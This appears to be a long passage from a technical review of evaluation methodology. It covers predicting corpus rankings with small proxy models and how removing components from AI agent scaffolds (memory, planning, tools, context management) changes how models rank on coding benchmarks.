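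Koh and colleagues used models with fewer than 100 million parameters to rank the 25 DataDecide corpora, with a decision accuracy of 80.8%. The other scores they tried, including correct probability, needed between 100 and 733 times as much compute to do as well. They averaged over only two benchmarks, ARC Challenge and a test of common sense, because harder reasoning benchmarks are too noisy at this scale. They have therefore shown that the method needs much less compute, but not yet on the kind of task they designed it for.

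rBridge, which uses a small model to predict the accuracy of larger ones, was also tested on harder tasks. A one-billion-parameter model predicted the accuracy of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and programming. At 32 billion parameters, rBridge explained 82.6% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 31.2% for the small model's own accuracy. But all of these models trained on the same corpus. The variation came from the amount of training, which ranged from 250 billion to 3,750 billion tokens. The experiment therefore shows that rBridge can predict how much a model will gain from more of the same data, which is useful for deciding when to stop training, but not that it can choose between corpora for a 32-billion-parameter model.

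Koh and colleagues compared corpora above DataDecide's scale only once, with two corpora and a seven-billion-parameter target. rBridge ranked the two correctly on all five benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same corpus was better on four of the five, so always picking it would have been right four times. The exception was MATH500, where the two large models scored 2.8% and 3.6%, a difference of four problems. On the common-sense test, rBridge predicted 54.3% for a model that scored 44.6%, but it still ranked the corpora correctly because the other corpus was well ahead at 60.4%.

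Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also have the small model read a worked solution, but they calculate 80 scores from it by combining ten ways of scoring each token with eight ways of weighting it. Each score is a weighted average over a solution's tokens, averaged again over the questions. The score that did best on DataDecide checks whether each token in the solution is among the five to which the small model gives the highest probability at that point, and gives more weight to common tokens. It needs only the text of the solution, so the solutions could come from a person or from a commercial model whose probabilities are not public.

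With this score, a 4-million-parameter model reached a decision accuracy above 85% using about 0.001% of the target compute. Patel and colleagues estimate that ranking the corpora equally well by benchmark accuracy would take roughly 10,000 times as much compute. The 4-million-parameter model also ranked the corpora better with this score than a 150-million-parameter model did with benchmark accuracy, so at least over this range, the choice of what to measure mattered more than the size of the model.

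The 85% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because Patel and colleagues picked the best of their 80 scores after seeing how each one did. Another of their experiments, which ranked 18 finished models on six reasoning benchmarks, gives an idea of how much this can matter. The best single score, chosen with all the results in view, had an average Spearman's rho of 0.62. When they chose the score on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, the average was 0.54. The best score for that task also differed from the best one for DataDecide, so a developer with a new set of corpora can't be sure which of the 80 to use.

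### Why a change of data is easier to predict

rBridge had been the best published method for ranking corpora on DataDecide, but in the experiment with 18 finished models it ranked them with a rho of only 0.33, about the same as the models' loss on ordinary web text. The models ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and came from six families, with different designs, training data and further training after pretraining. Any of these differences can change the probability a model assigns to a given solution without a matching change in its ability to solve the problem. DataDecide models of the same size differ only in their training data and random starting points, so they share most distortions from other sources.

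Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, directly measured the effect of changing the training data. They trained small models and a 760-million-parameter reference model on each of ten training sets. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and four were chosen by automatic selection methods. For each of six test sets, they calculated the correlation between a small model's loss and the reference model's loss across the ten training sets. A high correlation means that training sets that give the small model a lower loss also tend to give the large one a lower loss, even if the small model's losses are much higher throughout.

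The correlations were generally high for models with 57 million parameters, which used 175 times less compute than the reference model. These models had about 13 times fewer parameters, and the rest of the compute saving came from training on less text. At 40 million parameters, with 370 times less compute, the correlation was poor on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two tests of factual question answering, but remained high on the other four tests. The smallest usable proxy model therefore depends on the test. Even with larger proxies, SQuAD and TriviaQA had lower correlations than the other tests.

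Khaddaj and colleagues also found that a small model can score no better than chance on HellaSwag while its loss correlates closely with the reference model's. This result, from different models and corpora than DataDecide's, supports the case for measuring probabilities.

However, a high correlation is easier to achieve than a correct ranking. Wikipedia and general web-crawl text affect a model very differently, and a few such contrasts among ten training sets can produce a high correlation even if several close pairs are in the wrong order. DataDecide includes many close pairs, such as Dolma with and without one of its sources. This may partly explain why its 150-million-parameter models ranked a fifth of the pairs incorrectly with only about 50 times less compute than the target. Magnusson and colleagues also ranked by accuracy rather than loss, which may have contributed.

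Choosing individual documents may be even more demanding. In another experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to estimate which training examples would help on a particular test, then trained the 760-million-parameter model on those examples. Small models of every size made better selections than random choice. But the benefit began to shrink when the small model's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's, whereas the losses still agreed at a 175-fold gap.

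### From one billion parameters to frontier models

DataDecide's target model, with one billion parameters, is small by current standards. The largest model that Koh and colleagues studied, with 32 billion parameters and 3,750 billion training tokens, took about 1,000 times as much compute to train, and developers of frontier models use far more. The step from 150 million parameters to one billion multiplies compute by only about 50. A decision accuracy of 80% across that step is weak evidence of the accuracy across a step of 1,000 times or more, especially when the curves for different corpora often cross. A corpus that is best at one billion parameters could lose its lead at ten billion, and the results from the DataDecide models would not reveal the change.

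Some causes of ranking changes appear only in larger runs. Magnusson and colleagues trained every model on the same ratio of tokens to parameters and none on more than 100 billion tokens. A strict quality filter may leave enough text for runs of that size but not for one of several trillion tokens, so the developer would have to repeat the text or accept a looser filter. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that the better of two repetition counts changed between models of 35 and 80 million parameters. Training settings can also change the ranking. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a small increase in the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model's parameters, reversed the ranking of two corpora.

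The benchmarks are another limitation. Magnusson and colleagues chose multiple-choice tests that suit models of up to one billion parameters, and say that a larger target would need different ones. Frontier developers want models that can write software or carry out research over many steps, and results from a one-billion-parameter target can't show which corpus is best for that. Patel and colleagues know of no collection like DataDecide for reasoning tasks. Frontier models also go through further training after pretraining, and this could change which corpus is best. Koh and colleagues found that rBridge was still a good predictor of a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy after a short round of such training, but they again used only one pretraining corpus.

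Koh and colleagues propose using small runs in stages, much like successive halving in architecture search. A developer would first use models with fewer than 100 million parameters to discard the weakest corpora, then compare the remaining corpora using one-billion-parameter models and a curve fitted to an earlier large run. Koh and colleagues have not tested the full procedure, and it would discard a corpus whose advantage appears only in large models.

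## Ways of removing components from an agent, and why the order of removal matters

Evaluators can also reduce an agent by removing parts of its scaffold while keeping the same model. Researchers call this an ablation when they hold everything else fixed and rerun the evaluation. They mostly use ablations to learn how much each component contributes, but the same runs can show whether a stripped agent is a good stand-in for the complete one.

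The effect of stripping a scaffold is hard to predict because its parts use one another's output. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of eleven scaffolds and identified seven recurring subsystems, including tools, memory, safety controls and the coordination of sub-agents. The simplest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and gives the model one tool, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has 43 tools. An evaluator removing components could stop at many points between the two.

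### Five designs

The standard design is to remove one component at a time from the complete agent and test the agent without it. This shows what each component adds when all the others are present. An agent with five components requires six configurations, including the complete agent. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) reports such a test on a robot, which completed 47% of 100 episodes with all its components, 41% without its visual memory, and 35% without the component that adjusts the position of its base.

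An evaluator can instead start from a bare agent and add each component on its own. This also takes six configurations, and it measures what each component does without the others, so a component that needs another one to work will look useless.

In a cumulative design, the evaluator removes components one after another without putting any back. With five components, this means testing six configurations, from the full agent to the bare one. The drop in performance at each step depends on which components have already been removed, and five components can be removed in 120 different orders.

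Testing every combination, known as a full factorial design, covers all of these cases and also measures interactions. It takes 2^n configurations for n components, or 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. The interaction between two components is the score with both, minus the score with only the first, minus the score with only the second, plus the score with neither. It is zero when their contributions add up. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a smaller design for four components, which runs a chosen 8 of the 16 combinations. Those 8 separate each component's own effect from the two-way interactions, but they don't separate all the interactions from one another.

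The last approach condenses the factorial scores into one number per component. A component's Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is its average contribution over every order in which someone could add the components to the bare agent. For component i it is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other components, including the empty set. |S| is the number of components in S, and v(S) is the score of an agent that has only those components. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the components in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is how much adding component i to S changes the score. The components' values add up to the difference in score between the complete agent and the bare one. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies the method to agents'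 planning, reasoning and action modules.

Comparing systems multiplies the number of runs, because each system must be tested in every configuration. With ten agents, five components and five runs per configuration, removing one component at a time takes 300 benchmark runs, and testing every combination of components (a full factorial design) takes 1,600. An evaluator who only wants to know whether one stripped scaffold ranks the ten agents correctly needs 100 runs, half with the complete scaffold and half with the stripped one. The larger designs are useful for explaining why a ranking reversed, or for predicting how another reduction would affect the ranking.

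### When one removal breaks another component

Suppose agents A and B each have a memory and a planner. A's planner reads a list of completed steps from memory to choose the next one. B's planner uses only the task description and makes no difference to B's score.

| Components kept | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and planner | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Planner only | 48 | 54 | −6 |
| Memory only | 58 | 56 | 2 |
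| Neither | 57 | 54 | 3 |

If the evaluator removes memory first, A's planner reads an empty list and makes the agent repeat finished work. A loses 12 points and B loses 2, so the mean score error is 7 and B takes the lead. When the evaluator also removes the planner, A's model again chooses its own next step from the recent text still available to it, and A recovers to 57. The mean error falls to 2.5 and A leads again, so removing both components gives a more accurate ranking than removing memory alone.

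Removing the planner first avoids the problem, because A then leads by 2 points after the first removal and by 3 after the second. Both orders end with the same bare agents, but an evaluator who stopped after one removal would pick the right agent only if the planner had been removed first.

With two components, the Shapley value averages over only two orders. Adding memory first to bare agent A raises the score by 1 point, from 57 to 58. Adding it after the planner raises the score by 12, from 48 to 60. Memory's Shapley value is therefore 6.5. The planner lowers A's score by 9 points when added first and raises it by 2 when added second, so its Shapley value is −3.5. The two values sum to 3, the total gain from 57 to 60. The interaction is 60 − 58 − 48 + 57 = 11 points. For B, memory adds 2 points and the planner adds none, in either order.

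These averages would have predicted the results of the reduced tests poorly. Based on them, removing memory would lower A's score by 4.5 points more than B's, leaving A half a point behind, but A actually ends up 6 points behind. Similarly, A would gain 3.5 points by losing its planner, but it actually loses 2. An evaluator who plans to use a particular combination has to test that combination.

### Three estimates from the same scores

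In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The agents answered 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 by how much their wording overlapped with the correct answer. The agent scored 0.047 with none of the components and 0.210 with all five. In the table, the Shapley values are Liu's, and the other two columns are differences between Liu's scores.

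| Component | Gain when added to the bare agent | Loss when removed from the complete agent | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.237 | 0.183 | 0.177 |
| Reasoning instructions | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| Reflection | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Memory | 0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 |
| Total | 0.283 | 0.204 | 0.164 |

The complete agent scored 0.163 higher than the bare one, so both one-at-a-time designs overstate the total gain. Memory appears to help a bare agent but harm a complete one.

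But these figures come from a single run of each configuration. When Liu repeated 16 of the configurations with ten random seeds, the complete agent averaged 0.177 with memory and 0.170 without it, so the harm from memory disappeared. In the single run, adding the reasoning instructions to an agent with only tools lowered its score by 0.067, while adding them to an agent with tools, planning and reflection raised it by 0.094. Over ten seeds, the drop shrank to 0.018, which chance could easily explain. Adding everything at once still lowered the average score, from 0.233 with tools alone to 0.177 for the complete agent.

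Liu also found that a sum of five fixed effects, one for each component and with no interactions, accounted for 91.6% of the variation across the 32 combinations. It predicted left-out combinations better than a formula with a term for every pair of components. However, whether an agent has tools accounts for about 86% of the variation by itself. Interactions that are small on this scale could still reorder agents with similar scores.

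The 70-billion-parameter version of the same model scored higher than the 8-billion one in all 32 combinations, so no choice of components would have reversed their ranking. Its lead ranged from 0.001 to 0.244. Removing reflection from an agent with tools and reflection raised the small model's score by 0.072 and lowered the large model's by the same amount, which cut the large model's lead by 0.144. A change of that size could reverse the ranking of two models whose scores were less than 0.144 apart. Liu ran the large model only once per configuration, so the size of the change is uncertain.

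### Whether separate gains add up to the whole

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, used an AI agent to improve a coding scaffold over ten rounds. The initial scaffold had only a tool for running commands. With GPT-5.4 as the model, it solved 69.7% of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, and the final scaffold solved 77.0%, a gain of 7.3 points. The team then added each of four finished components to the initial scaffold separately. Long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points, tools by 3.3, and middleware (code that intervenes between the model's steps) by 2.2. The system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) lowered it by 2.3 points.

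The effects of the four components add up to 8.8 points, only 1.5 more than the complete scaffold gained, and one task is worth 1.1 points. Lin and colleagues conclude that the effects do not simply add up, but they count only the three gains, which total 11.1 points, and leave out the component that lowered the score. The 1.5-point difference combines the errors of six scores and counts the error in the initial score three times. If each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as Bjarnason and colleagues found on a larger benchmark, the difference has a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. The overall scores are therefore compatible with purely additive effects and with sizeable interactions in either direction.

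The components show more signs of interaction when the tasks are split by difficulty. On the 55 medium tasks, their separate effects add up to 18.1 points, but the complete scaffold gained 10.0. On the 30 hard tasks, the scaffold with only the new memory solved 63.3% and the complete one 53.3%, a difference of three tasks. Lin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy between the memory, middleware and prompt, which all push the agent to re-check finished work and so together use up its turns on the same check.

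If two components do the same job, removing either one lowers the score little because the other remains, so an evaluator who tests only single removals may conclude that neither matters. When components are instead added one at a time, a component that depends on others can look worse than it would in the complete scaffold. The new system prompt lowered the score by 2.3 points when added alone, but its instructions relied on the other three components, so this result doesn't show that the prompt harms the complete scaffold. The published comparison doesn't test the complete scaffold without the prompt, which would show whether it does.

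Showing that components matter takes less data than ranking them. *YouRA* (2026) reports four tests of a research agent, each with only one component removed, over 30 matched cases. Each removal significantly lowered the score, but the data were not enough to determine which component mattered most. Larger comparisons exist for coding agents, including the 176 matched settings in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026).

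### Agents that rebuild a missing tool

Removing a tool doesn't always remove the ability it provides. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by several governments' AI safety institutes and related bodies. The cybersecurity part used agents built on two open models, labelled Model E and Model F. The agents tried to solve security puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks), with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. They had tools for running Bash commands (instructions typed to the operating system), a tool for running Python scripts, and a text editor. The testers removed the Python tool in one variation and the Bash tools in another, but kept the text editor in both.

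Bash and Python both remained installed on the test machine, so agents without the Python tool ran Python from the Bash command line, and agents without the Bash tools ran Bash commands from Python scripts. They also used the text editor more, nearly twice as often for Model F and seven times as often for Model E. Success rates fell slightly. Model E's fell most when it had no Bash tools, while for Model F it made little difference which tool was missing.

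The workarounds used far more tokens. On Intercode, removing the Python tool increased total use by 604 million tokens for Model E and 372 million for Model F. Seah and colleagues give these increases as 13 times and 120 times, respectively. Across all attempts, the increase averaged about 765,000 tokens per attempt for Model E and 470,000 for Model F.

The main statistical analysis found no significant effect from removing either tool. It let the effect of temperature differ between the two AI models but estimated one shared effect for each tool removal, so it can't show whether a removal hurt one model more than the other. The ranking could change only if it did. Model E tended to do better overall but also lost more without Bash, which would narrow its lead.

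The order of removal also matters when two components can substitute for each other. Removing the first lowers performance only a little because the agent can use the second instead, but removing the second then lowers it a lot. A cumulative test therefore attributes the combined effect to whichever component is removed second. Seah and colleagues suggest that future tests uninstall Python altogether, or block it from running Bash commands. Agents that are good at improvising would then lose an advantage they kept in the milder test, so the two tests could rank the same agents differently.

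### Matching budgets, prompts and tasks

An ablation measures a component's effect only if nothing else changes. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that if an evaluator removes an agent's memory and also changes its prompt, token budget or tasks, the difference in score reflects the combined effect of all the changes. The additional changes can also alter the ranking, because they may lower some systems' scores more than others.

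In the joint tests, a limit of 2.5 million tokens gave the agent enough tokens for the workarounds. With a limit of 500,000, many of those attempts would probably have run out, and removing the Python tool would have looked much more damaging. The evaluator should give both versions the limit that the full system will have, and report how many tokens each one used.

Prompts are harder to match because removing a tool makes part of the prompt false. Seah and colleagues deliberately left the prompts unchanged, and the agents sometimes tried to call tools that no longer existed. Some of the extra effort may therefore have come from the misleading instructions. Deleting the tool's description avoids this, but it changes the prompt along with the tool. In Liu's experiment, the tool component also contained the command for submitting a final answer, so agents without tools lost that command too,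 which may account for part of the large effect of tools. Wording can also change the rankings even when the components stay the same. When Liu rewrote the instructions in three equivalent versions, Spearman's rho between the resulting rankings of six configurations was only 0.14 to 0.49.

The tasks have to give the component a chance to be useful. Jarmak recommends comparing agents with and without memory on tasks for which the memory holds something relevant, and reporting results for the full set separately. The evaluator also needs to check that the agent used the component. In one of Jarmak's benchmarks, an agent worked on a task for 41 turns without calling the tool under test, so that task did not measure the tool's value. The evaluator should decide how to exclude such tasks before seeing the scores, because choosing them afterwards can create an effect that isn't real.

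### Scoring agents with their scaffolds taken away

Most ablations remove components from an agent to learn about the complete agent. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) proposes that evaluations of general intelligence include performance after removal in a system's score. The evaluator would test each system with its full scaffold, then with a degraded one, then with none. A degraded scaffold might have 30% of the entries in its retrieval database missing or corrupted, a fifth of its usual context length, or weaker tools.

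Reynolds aims to distinguish scaffolds that extend an ability from scaffolds that substitute for a missing one. If the scaffolds extend an ability, each removal should lower the score by less than 20 percentage points and preserve the system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses. If they substitute for a missing ability, the first removal should lower the score by more than 30 points, or the second should cause near-total collapse. In Reynolds's illustrative examples, a system of the first kind falls from 80% to 70% to 65%, and one of the second kind falls from 80% to 45% to 20%. Reynolds did not run the protocol on any system, and no data yet support the proposed thresholds.

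The protocol could also miss the kind of failure in the worked example. Agent A's scores of 60, 48 and 57 would count as graceful because no step lowers the score by 20 points, even though its planner stops working properly without memory. The test for a preserved pattern is also lenient, because Reynolds's threshold of 0.7 on a stability index corresponds to a correlation of only 0.4 between a system's scores across ten abilities before and after the change.

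Barbaste and colleagues share the opposing view that tools are part of the system. Jarmak objects that people evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems. On this view, a score without tools describes an agent that nobody will use. Reynolds partly agrees, comparing good scaffolds to the notebooks and calculators that make people more capable, but wants the score to reflect what a system can do when its scaffold fails.

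When tests with and without the scaffold rank two agents differently, the better one to deploy depends on how often the scaffold will fail. Suppose one agent scores 85 with its retrieval database and 20 without it, while another scores 80 and 65. If the database is unavailable for a fraction q of tasks, the first agent averages 85 − 65q and the second 80 − 15q. These averages are equal at q = 0.1, so the first agent is the better choice if the database is available for more than 90% of tasks, even though it scores 45 points lower in the test without scaffolds.

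## A coding agent with planning, tools or context management removed

Liu, Lin and colleagues, and Seah and colleagues each removed components from agents built on one or two models, which is too few to say much about a ranking. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Run-Ze Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four models in 176 settings in total and published every score, so anyone can check whether the models rank in the same order with a stripped coding agent as with the complete one. Fan and colleagues were studying a different question, whether planning, tools and context management help every coding agent or only some. They found that it depends on the model, which explains the largest ranking changes in their scores.

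### What each removal takes away

Fan and colleagues wrote a small scaffold with a fixed loop of up to 300 steps. They ran it with four models on SWE-bench Verified and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Three of the models were sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, which gave a rough scale of capability within one family. They included the fourth, Mistral-Medium-3.5 with 128 billion parameters, to check whether the results hold outside that family.

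The planning component is a to-do list. The model updates it through a tool, and the scaffold shows it to the model before every turn. Removing the component takes away the tool, the instructions for using it and the reminders. The model can still plan in its own reasoning, so the test measures the value of the list, not of planning in general.

With the tools in place, the model has bash and separate functions to read, write, edit, list and search files and to fetch web pages. The bash-only agent has to do all of this by typing commands. Its edits also bypass two safeguards against mistakes. The file tools won't change an existing file that the model hasn't read, and after they edit a Python file, the scaffold automatically checks for errors such as undefined names. Fan and colleagues also rewrote the instructions for the bash-only agent, so the test measures the combined effect of all these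 changes.

Context management deals with the length of an agent's history, which grows with every turn. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. Fan and colleagues compared five methods, labelled T0 to T4, in windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens. The table describes each method and gives its average success rate across the four models on SWE-bench Verified, calculated from the published scores.

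| Level | What happens as the history fills the window | 32k window | 128k window |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and the run fails if the history outgrows the window | 10.0% | 48.1% |
| T1 | The scaffold replaces old tool results with short stubs | 44.9% | 50.8% |
| T2 | As T1, but the model can recall the original results | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| T3 | The model summarises the oldest turns | 46.3% | 50.0% |
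| T4 | As T2, with summaries if the history is still too long | 45.7% | 50.9% |

The levels aren't strictly cumulative, because T3 has summaries but no stubs. T4 inserts stubs when the history reaches 60% of the usable window and summarises at 85%, while T1, T2 and T3 do nothing until 85%.

Fan and colleagues tested five levels in each of four context windows, which makes 20 settings. The complete agent has T4, a 128k window, planning and the predefined tools, and the other settings can be compared with it. Two more settings each remove one part from this agent, either planning or the predefined tools. With four models and two benchmarks, the 22 settings make 176 combinations. They ran each task once per setting.

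### Why a small window hurts some models more

Context management raised success mainly by keeping runs from overflowing the context window. No SWE-bench runs overflowed with it, but without it an average of 78.7% overflowed a 32k window and 8.7% overflowed a 128k window. So its average benefit on SWE-bench shrank from 35.7 percentage points at 32k to 2.7 at 128k. On Terminal-Bench, the benefit shrank from 9.5 points to 2.8.

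Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the purpose of each turn or action, such as finding the relevant code, fixing it or checking the fix. Human annotators agreed with about 94% of the labels they checked. In the 32k window without context management, the median SWE-bench run lasted 20 to 30 turns, depending on the model, and most runs ended while the agent was still looking for the relevant code. Context management extended the median to between 50 and 180 turns, which gave agents time to finish, but at any given turn they were doing much the same mix of work as before.

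A model that takes many turns needs context management most, even if it is highly capable. Nemotron 550B scored 65.8% on SWE-bench with the complete agent. Without context management, it scored 59.8% with a 128k context window and 6.4% with a 32k window, the lowest 32k score of the four models. Its median run at 128k without management took 70 turns, compared with 50 for Mistral, 39 for Nemotron 30B and 33 for Nemotron 120B.

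The type of context management made little difference to the agent's success, but T4 was the cheapest in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations. Letting the model recall old tool results added almost nothing. T2 beat T1 in 15 of 32 comparisons and lost in 14, and in more than half of the settings that offered recall, the model never used it.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found a similar benefit in an even smaller window of 20,480 tokens. Shortening older tool results raised the number of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169, and the same rules helped three other models without retuning. The modified scaffold also intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled, so the shortening may not account for all of the improvement.

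Context compression can also hurt performance. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added components one at a time to mini-SWE-agent and tested them on ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. Compression lowered the score by 4.9 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hu and colleagues suggest that it discarded requirements and debugging details that the agent needed later. Their limit was 350,000 tokens, so the uncompressed runs were probably unlikely to overflow, and compression had little benefit to offset the lost detail.

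### Why planning and tools help some models and not others

The table gives the success rate and average cost per task for the complete agent and for the two agents with a component removed.

| Benchmark | Model | Complete | No planning | Bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron 30B | 25.2%, $0.09 | 13.6%, $0.02 | 10.2%, $0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron 120B | 44.0%, $0.34 | 46.6%, $0.25 | 42.4%, $0.35 |
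| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron 550B | 65.8%, $2.33 | 67.8%, $3.31 | 69.4%, $1.11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Mistral | 68.6%, $3.14 | 69.0%, $4.65 | 45.4%, $1.72 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron 30B | 13.5%, $0.14 | 9.0%, $0.08 | 3.4%, $0.02 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron 120B | 28.1%, $0.28 | 28.1%, $0.38 | 23.6%, $0.41 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron 550B | 44.9%, $2.43 | 46.1%, $2.52 | 50.6%, $1.70 |
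| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Mistral | 37.1%, $2.22 | 39.3%, $3.71 | 43.8%, $2.75 |

Nemotron 30B often stopped early without the to-do list. Its median SWE-bench run lasted 5 turns instead of 40, and 68.6% of runs ended before the model had edited any code, compared with 27.8% with the list. Nemotron 550B and Mistral had the opposite problem and kept checking fixes they had already made. The list cut Nemotron 550B's median run from 108 turns to 74 and Mistral's from 68 to 53, mostly by reducing repeated checks. This lowered their SWE-bench costs by about 30%. Their success rates fell by 2.0 and 0.4 points, respectively, but two runs of the same agent might differ by as much.

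Fan and colleagues conclude that planning raises the success of weaker models and mainly saves money for stronger ones. The evidence for the claim about weaker models comes from one model, Nemotron 30B. Of the eight comparisons with and without planning, only the one for that model on SWE-bench showed a statistically significant difference in success. Nemotron 120B gained nothing from planning on either benchmark, although it solved fewer than half of the SWE-bench issues and so had plenty of room to improve.

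Removing the predefined tools affected the models for different reasons. Nemotron 30B kept calling the missing tools. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after such a call, and its average run fell from 71 turns to 15. Seah and colleagues also saw agents call missing tools, but they had left the tool descriptions in the prompt. Fan and colleagues had removed the descriptions, so Nemotron 30B was probably calling tools it had learned to use in training. Its low score may therefore have less to do with how well it writes bash commands than with its failure to use bash consistently.

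Nemotron 550B did better with bash alone. On SWE-bench, it also cost less than half as much, made 32% fewer tool calls and did more in each one. The median size of its largest edit rose from 18 lines to 54, and it less often patched a file it had already changed.

With only bash, Mistral lost 23.2 points on SWE-bench but gained 6.7 on Terminal-Bench. With all its tools, it had used bash for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench but only 40% on SWE-bench, so it lost much more of what it normally relied on in SWE-bench. The missing edit checks can't explain most of the loss, because Mistral often failed before it edited anything. A third of its bash-only SWE-bench runs ended without an edit, compared with 1.2% for the complete agent. Based on the published percentages, runs that failed because the model never got to the right file rose from about 25 to 113, which accounts for roughly three quarters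 of the additional failures.

Removing tools may have little effect on a model that works well with either a shell or file-editing tools. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 35 or 36 of them in three ordinary runs, 36 and 37 without the file-editing tools, and 34 with the editing tools but no shell. The cost per task stayed about the same. A set of 45 tasks can reveal only large effects, but it would probably have revealed a loss as large as Mistral's.

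Whether a scaffold helps stronger or weaker models more can depend on the task. Hu and colleagues found that a fuller scaffold helped weaker Qwen models most at fixing issues in existing code, while on ProgramBench only the strongest models consistently benefited. Removing the scaffold would therefore tend to widen the gap between strong and weak models on issue-fixing tasks and narrow it on tasks like ProgramBench's.

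### Counting reversed pairs

Fan and colleagues' tables also show how well each stripped agent ranks the four models. The counts below are calculated from those tables and do not appear in the paper. With the complete agent, the order on SWE-bench is Mistral, Nemotron 550B, Nemotron 120B and Nemotron 30B. The order on Terminal-Bench is the same except that Nemotron 550B comes first and Mistral second.

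Comparing six pairs of models in each of the 21 settings other than the complete agent gives 126 comparisons per benchmark. On SWE-bench, 6 are reversed, and on Terminal-Bench, 7 are reversed and 4 are tied. The reduced agents therefore put the models in the right order in 93% of all comparisons. The next table gives the number of reversals for each level and window, with SWE-bench before the slash and Terminal-Bench after it.

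| Level | 32k | 64k | 96k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 (one tie) | 0 / 0 (one tie) | 0 / 0 (one tie) |
| T1 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 (one tie) |
| T2 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| T3 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| T4 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Complete agent |

Removing planning reversed no pairs on either benchmark. Removing the predefined tools reversed one on SWE-bench and none on Terminal-Bench.

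The 93% is less reassuring for someone who only wants to choose the best model. All 13 reversals involve Nemotron 550B, and in 9 of them it swaps places with Mistral. These two models rank first and second with the complete agent on both benchmarks. Choosing the top scorer in a reduced setting would have given the wrong model in 9 of the 42 settings and a tie in 4. The wrong choice would have meant a success rate 2.8 points lower on SWE-bench or 7.9 points lower on Terminal-Bench.

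### Which reversals are real

Some of the reversals are probably noise. On SWE-bench, Nemotron 550B led Mistral by 1.0 point with T2 at 96k and by 0.4 at 128k. If single runs have the standard deviation of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, the gap between two models has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so leads this small are very weak evidence of which model is better. Mistral's 2.8-point lead with the complete agent could also be noise.

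Terminal-Bench is noisier because it has fewer tasks. When Liu and Han reran unchanged agents on their 45 hard tasks, the outcome typically changed on 13% of them. At that rate, the gap between two models on 89 tasks would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Noise of that size could easily explain the two T3 reversals at 96k and 128k, where Mistral led by four tasks and by one. It could also explain why Nemotron 120B came out 0.4 points ahead of Nemotron 550B with T1 at 32k.

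The other eight reversals have clearer causes. On SWE-bench, Nemotron 550B leads Nemotron 120B by 21.8 points with the complete agent. Removing context management and cutting the window to 32k lowered the larger model's score by 59.4 points and the smaller one's by 32.6, which put the larger model 5 points behind. Nemotron 550B also fell behind Nemotron 30B at 32k, and it was still behind Nemotron 120B at 64k. The T0 agent at 32k is cheaper, at $1.22 per SWE-bench task for all four models compared with $5.90 for the complete agent, but it ranks the second-best model last.

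The largest reversal is on SWE-bench, when the agents have only bash. Mistral's score fell 23.2 points and Nemotron 550B's rose 3.6, so Mistral went from slightly ahead of Nemotron to 24 points behind it.

The remaining four reversals are between Nemotron 550B and Mistral on Terminal-Bench at 32k, where Mistral led with every kind of context management. Averaged over T1 to T4, Mistral led 40.2% to 34.4% at 32k, while Nemotron 550B led 41.7% to 38.2% over the three larger windows. This consistency suggests that the small window really does reverse the ranking of these two models. A likely reason is that Nemotron 550B takes more turns, so the scaffold discards more of its history.

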